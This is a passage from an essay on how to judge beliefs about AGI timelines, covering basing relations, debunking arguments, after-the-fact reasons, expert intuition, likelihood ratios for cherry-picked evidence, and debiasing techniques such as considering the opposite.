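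A person can also have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. In *Basing Is Conjuring*, Neta describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and remembers that dogs like it are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, a friend tells her that this dog is a Chinese Crested. She has two independent reasons to believe it, and might believe it because of either or both. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

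We can test for this link by asking what would happen if the reason failed. Suppose a programmer gives AGI a 70% chance by 2076 and says her reason is that METR's time horizon keeps doubling. METR then finds a serious error in its measurements, and she stays at 70%. Her belief probably didn't rest on the trend. The test isn't conclusive, because someone with several good reasons can lose one and still be fairly confident. So-Hyun would be right to still believe the dog was a Chinese Crested if her friend turned out to be joking. But a probability is more sensitive than a plain belief, and losing a real reason should lower it at least a little.

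The reasons for a belief can change over time. A student might adopt the fifty-year claim in 2020 because friends she admires believe it, but hold it in 2026 because of what AI can now do. If she would drop the claim were that evidence discredited, her friends' influence explains how she came to believe it but not why she still does. Someone who can't remember where a belief came from can still ask what would make them give it up now.

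### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Applied to AGI, it might run like this:

1. Nadia thinks AGI is likely by 2076 because the people she works with think so.
2. What her colleagues think has no connection with whether AGI will arrive by 2076.
3. So Nadia's belief is unjustified.

The answer depends on the second step. No future event can cause a present belief, even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, so we can't object to Nadia's belief because nothing in 2076 caused it. A barometer gives good evidence of tomorrow's rain because it responds to today's air pressure, which affects tomorrow's weather. Similarly, the opinions of Nadia's colleagues are good evidence about AGI only if they respond to present facts that make AGI more or less likely.

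Opinions in circles that expect AGI soon probably respond to evidence to some extent. Forecasters in them have moved their predicted dates both earlier and later as results came in. But some people in those circles were sure of AGI long before deep learning worked, so their opinion can't have depended on its success. It is therefore too strong to say that these opinions have no connection to the evidence, though the connection is often weaker than Nadia supposes. She should be less confident in her belief but need not give it up.

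A more ambitious version of the argument starts from the fact that many beliefs depend on accident. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who trained at Oxford, accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth. He noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford generally accepted it while those trained at Harvard generally rejected it, and he thought that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Someone at an AI company who expects AGI might similarly suspect that they would be a sceptic if they had taken a job in an economics department.

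The usual reply is that distrusting beliefs because of how they arose would discredit almost everything we believe. If you had grown up in a medieval village, you wouldn't believe in bacteria, but that is no reason to doubt them now. We also can't insist that people prove their sources reliable before trusting them, because nobody can show that their eyesight or memory is reliable without using it.

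*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) offers a principle that avoids this result. We should lower our confidence in a belief to the extent that we have good reason, independent of that belief, to think we are mistaken. A belief's dependence on upbringing is not by itself such a reason. We have no independent reason to think that modern schools mislead people about bacteria. Cohen did have an independent reason to think he might be mistaken, because the philosophers at Harvard were as clever and well informed as those at Oxford, and at least one group had to be wrong.

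This principle works well against the objection, but it gives mixed results for AGI. Most specialists in the 1972 poll gave dates that were too early, while researchers' 2024 forecast for a famous mathematical problem was 28 years too late. Both errors are good independent reasons to think experts' dates are unreliable, but they are in opposite directions. They give someone who thinks AGI is 95% or 5% likely a reason to move towards the middle, but they give less guidance to someone at 55%.

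Even a successful debunking argument doesn't support the opposite belief. If Nadia discovers that her 70% came entirely from colleagues who knew nothing she didn't, she should return to whatever the rest of her evidence supports, which is about 41% by Laplace's rule if she knows only how long the search has lasted. White also distinguishes debunking from the reassessment of evidence that often accompanies it. A person who says "I only believe this because of my upbringing" may look at the evidence again and find it poor. In that case, the poor evidence undermines the belief, and the upbringing only prompted the reassessment.

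People use debunking arguments against their opponents more readily than against themselves. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers when we may dismiss other people's testimony as biased. A critic who wants to discount an AI executive's forecast has to show more than a motive, because the critic may have one too. They also have no neutral judge to appeal to. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One’s Own (Epistemic) Case*, observes that we often have no choice but to assess our own reasoning, as when someone rates a woman's qualifications slightly below a man's and has to ask whether prejudice affected the rating. The best such a person can do is learn how large the error usually is among people like them and correct for it.

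### Reasons that come later

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) gives a well-known argument against relying on reasons found after the conclusion. In its example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The owner of one box hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that this box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every fact that supports the claim. A curious investigator instead writes down all the evidence first, works out what it implies, and then writes the conclusion. The two sheets may look equally persuasive, but the arguer's conclusion depended on who was paying, so the reasons added above it don't make it more likely to be true.

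On this view, someone who decides at nineteen that AGI is near, or that AI is hype, and then spends ten years collecting arguments for that belief is no more likely to be right at twenty-nine. They will be more confident, though, because they have more arguments.

The argument is right about how much to trust the arguer, but the facts on the sheet can still be useful to a reader, who can check them and ask what was left out. Philosophers of science distinguish how a person discovers an idea from how people justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it correctly predicted how many different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms. This support came after the idea, but it counted in full because the predictions could have failed.

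Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, goes further in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) and argues that making up reasons for an action afterwards can be useful. People do many things out of instinct, habit or custom, without reasoning. These behaviours often contain information, because evolution, experience or earlier generations kept what worked. When a person asks what beliefs would have made the action sensible, they may turn some of that information into knowledge they can use elsewhere. Suppose a village soaks cassava roots for days before eating them, and nobody knows why. A villager who invents the explanation that raw cassava is harmful has rationalised the custom, but is also right, since raw cassava can release cyanide.

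The villager's invention works because the custom had already been tested by people who skipped the soaking and fell ill. Nobody has yet been able to check a feeling that AGI will arrive by 2076 against the result. But some narrower hunches have been tested. An engineer who has trained hundreds of neural networks may feel that a certain method will keep improving, and if she asks herself what would explain the feeling, she may discover something she had noticed but never put into words. Cushman's defence applies to her hunch about the method but gives little support to a date she infers from it.

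### When is it reasonable to trust intuition or other people?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over trusting intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, and Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who can sense that a floor is about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. An intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular, reliable clues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess players and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts usually don't. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure when neither condition is met.

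People forecasting AGI by 2076 lack timely feedback, since they may not learn the result for fifty years. It is less clear whether AI development follows regular patterns. Computing power and the prediction error of AI models have followed fairly steady trends, but the path to AGI may include discoveries that follow no pattern.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can have real expertise in some parts of their work and none in others, and may not notice when they cross from one to the other. An AI researcher who predicts whether a change in training will help learns the answer within days or weeks, and may make hundreds of such predictions. A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores can check several predictions each year. If either of them gives a date for AGI, it will sound just as expert. It would be better to ask the researcher which problems look hard, and why, than for a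 date.

Trusting other people is reasonable under similar conditions. Most of us rightly accept a doctor's diagnosis without checking it, because doctors have information we lack and medicine has a record we can examine. A person might reasonably rely on a METR researcher about what current AI systems can do. There is less reason to rely on that researcher's predicted date for AGI, and hardly any to rely on someone who repeats it.

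Shlegeris suggests two ways of listening to an expert in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. One is to learn what the expert would say about each question, even without knowing why, as Shlegeris often does with Paul Christiano. The other is to treat the talk as "scrap parts", ignoring the speaker's overall opinion and keeping only the arguments that would have seemed good if you had thought of them yourself. Shlegeris introduced the talk as the argument that convinced him, rather than one that should convince his audience. Listeners who only copied his 70% couldn't have updated it when the facts changed, whereas they could at least have checked his argument about talent by counting the researchers.

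### How much is a belief worth as evidence?

To address the worries about origin and timing, we compare how likely we would be to meet this belief, or hear this reason, if AGI is coming by 2076 with how likely we would be if it isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. We multiply the old odds of AGI by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose you give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2076, which is odds of two to three. Your friend Ruth, who works in AI, tells you that she thinks it is likely. You guess that 80% of people in her position would think so if AGI is coming, and that 60% would think so even if it isn't, because of the people around them. You multiply your odds by the ratio of those figures, about 1.33, and your estimate rises to 47%. If only 20% would think so when it isn't coming, the ratio is 4 and your estimate rises to 73%. If everyone in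 Ruth's position would think so either way, the ratio is 1 and your estimate stays at 40%, however sincere she is.

You then ask Ruth for her reasons, and she shows you three research findings that favour AGI. Suppose that any finding of this kind has a 60% chance of favouring AGI if AGI is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, and that the findings are independent of each other. If these were simply the first three she came across, the likelihood ratio is

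(0.6/0.4)³ ≈ 3.4,

and your original 40% becomes 69%.

But perhaps Ruth went through ten findings looking for three that she could use. Then you have learned only that at least three of the ten favoured AGI. That had a 99% chance of happening if AGI is coming and an 83% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is about 1.2. If you then learn that the other seven pointed the other way, the ratio for all ten is (0.6/0.4)³ × (0.4/0.6)⁷, or about 0.2.

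| How Ruth came to show you three favourable findings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| They were the first three she looked at | 3.4 | 69% |
| She picked them from ten, and you don't know about the rest | 1.2 | 44% |
| She picked them from ten, and the other seven were unfavourable | 0.2 | 12% |

The three findings are the same and equally true in every row. The calculation doesn't use the date when Ruth formed her belief. If she had believed in AGI since she was fifteen, but would have shown you the first three findings whatever they were, they would still count in full. Reasons found after a belief is formed are usually weaker because people who already have a conclusion tend to search selectively, as Ruth did when she picked three findings from ten.

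The table starts from 40%, not the 47% you reached after hearing Ruth's opinion, because her opinion may rest on these same findings and you would then be counting them twice. The real numbers are much less certain than these, and findings about AI are rarely independent. But the comparison applies equally to a doubter who lists three things AI still does badly. We need to know how many things the doubter tried.

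### Checks that help

Telling people to be objective does little good. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views for or against the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. Students who received no special instructions thought the study they agreed with was better done and ended up with more extreme views, and so did students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The bias disappeared among students told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Kunda's explanation for such findings is that wanting to be accurate helps only when people know a better way to reason.

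A believer in AGI who accepts METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed can ask whether they would also have accepted a finding of no acceleration, if METR had spent three months there and relied on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. A doubter can ask a similar question about the Riemann hypothesis, which a proof found with AI settled in November 2026: what would they have said if AI had tried and failed? Someone who would have counted the failure against AGI has to count the success in its favour, at least a little, though a person who thinks that proofs have nothing to do with general intelligence can ignore both.

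Other experiments support the method. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people judged more accurately how often they were right when they first wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong. Writing a reason in its favour didn't help. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing somebody else's high or low figure. The figure influenced their valuations, but less when they had first thought of arguments against it.

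Looking for too many objections to a belief can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that asking people for ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently made them more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. People found it hard to think of ten, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were no good alternatives. Someone who wants to test a belief about AGI should probably look for two or three serious objections rather than a long list.

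Kunda reports experiments by Philip Tetlock in which expecting to justify their judgements to others made people less biased, but only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. Believers and doubters can therefore benefit from writing down what would change their minds before the next result arrives. A believer at 70% might decide now to go down to 60% if no AI can do a video editor's job by the end of 2029. A doubter at 30% might decide to go up to 45% if one can. If neither changes their estimate once the date passes, they have learned that their beliefs rest on something other than this test.

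Some evidence suggests that habits like these improve real forecasts. In forecasting tournaments on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues gave some participants less than an hour of training, which included how to look for base rates and avoid common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) reports that the trained forecasters' scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of four years. But most of the questions had answers within a year, so participants could learn from their mistakes, and nobody yet knows whether the same training helps with a forecast for 2076.
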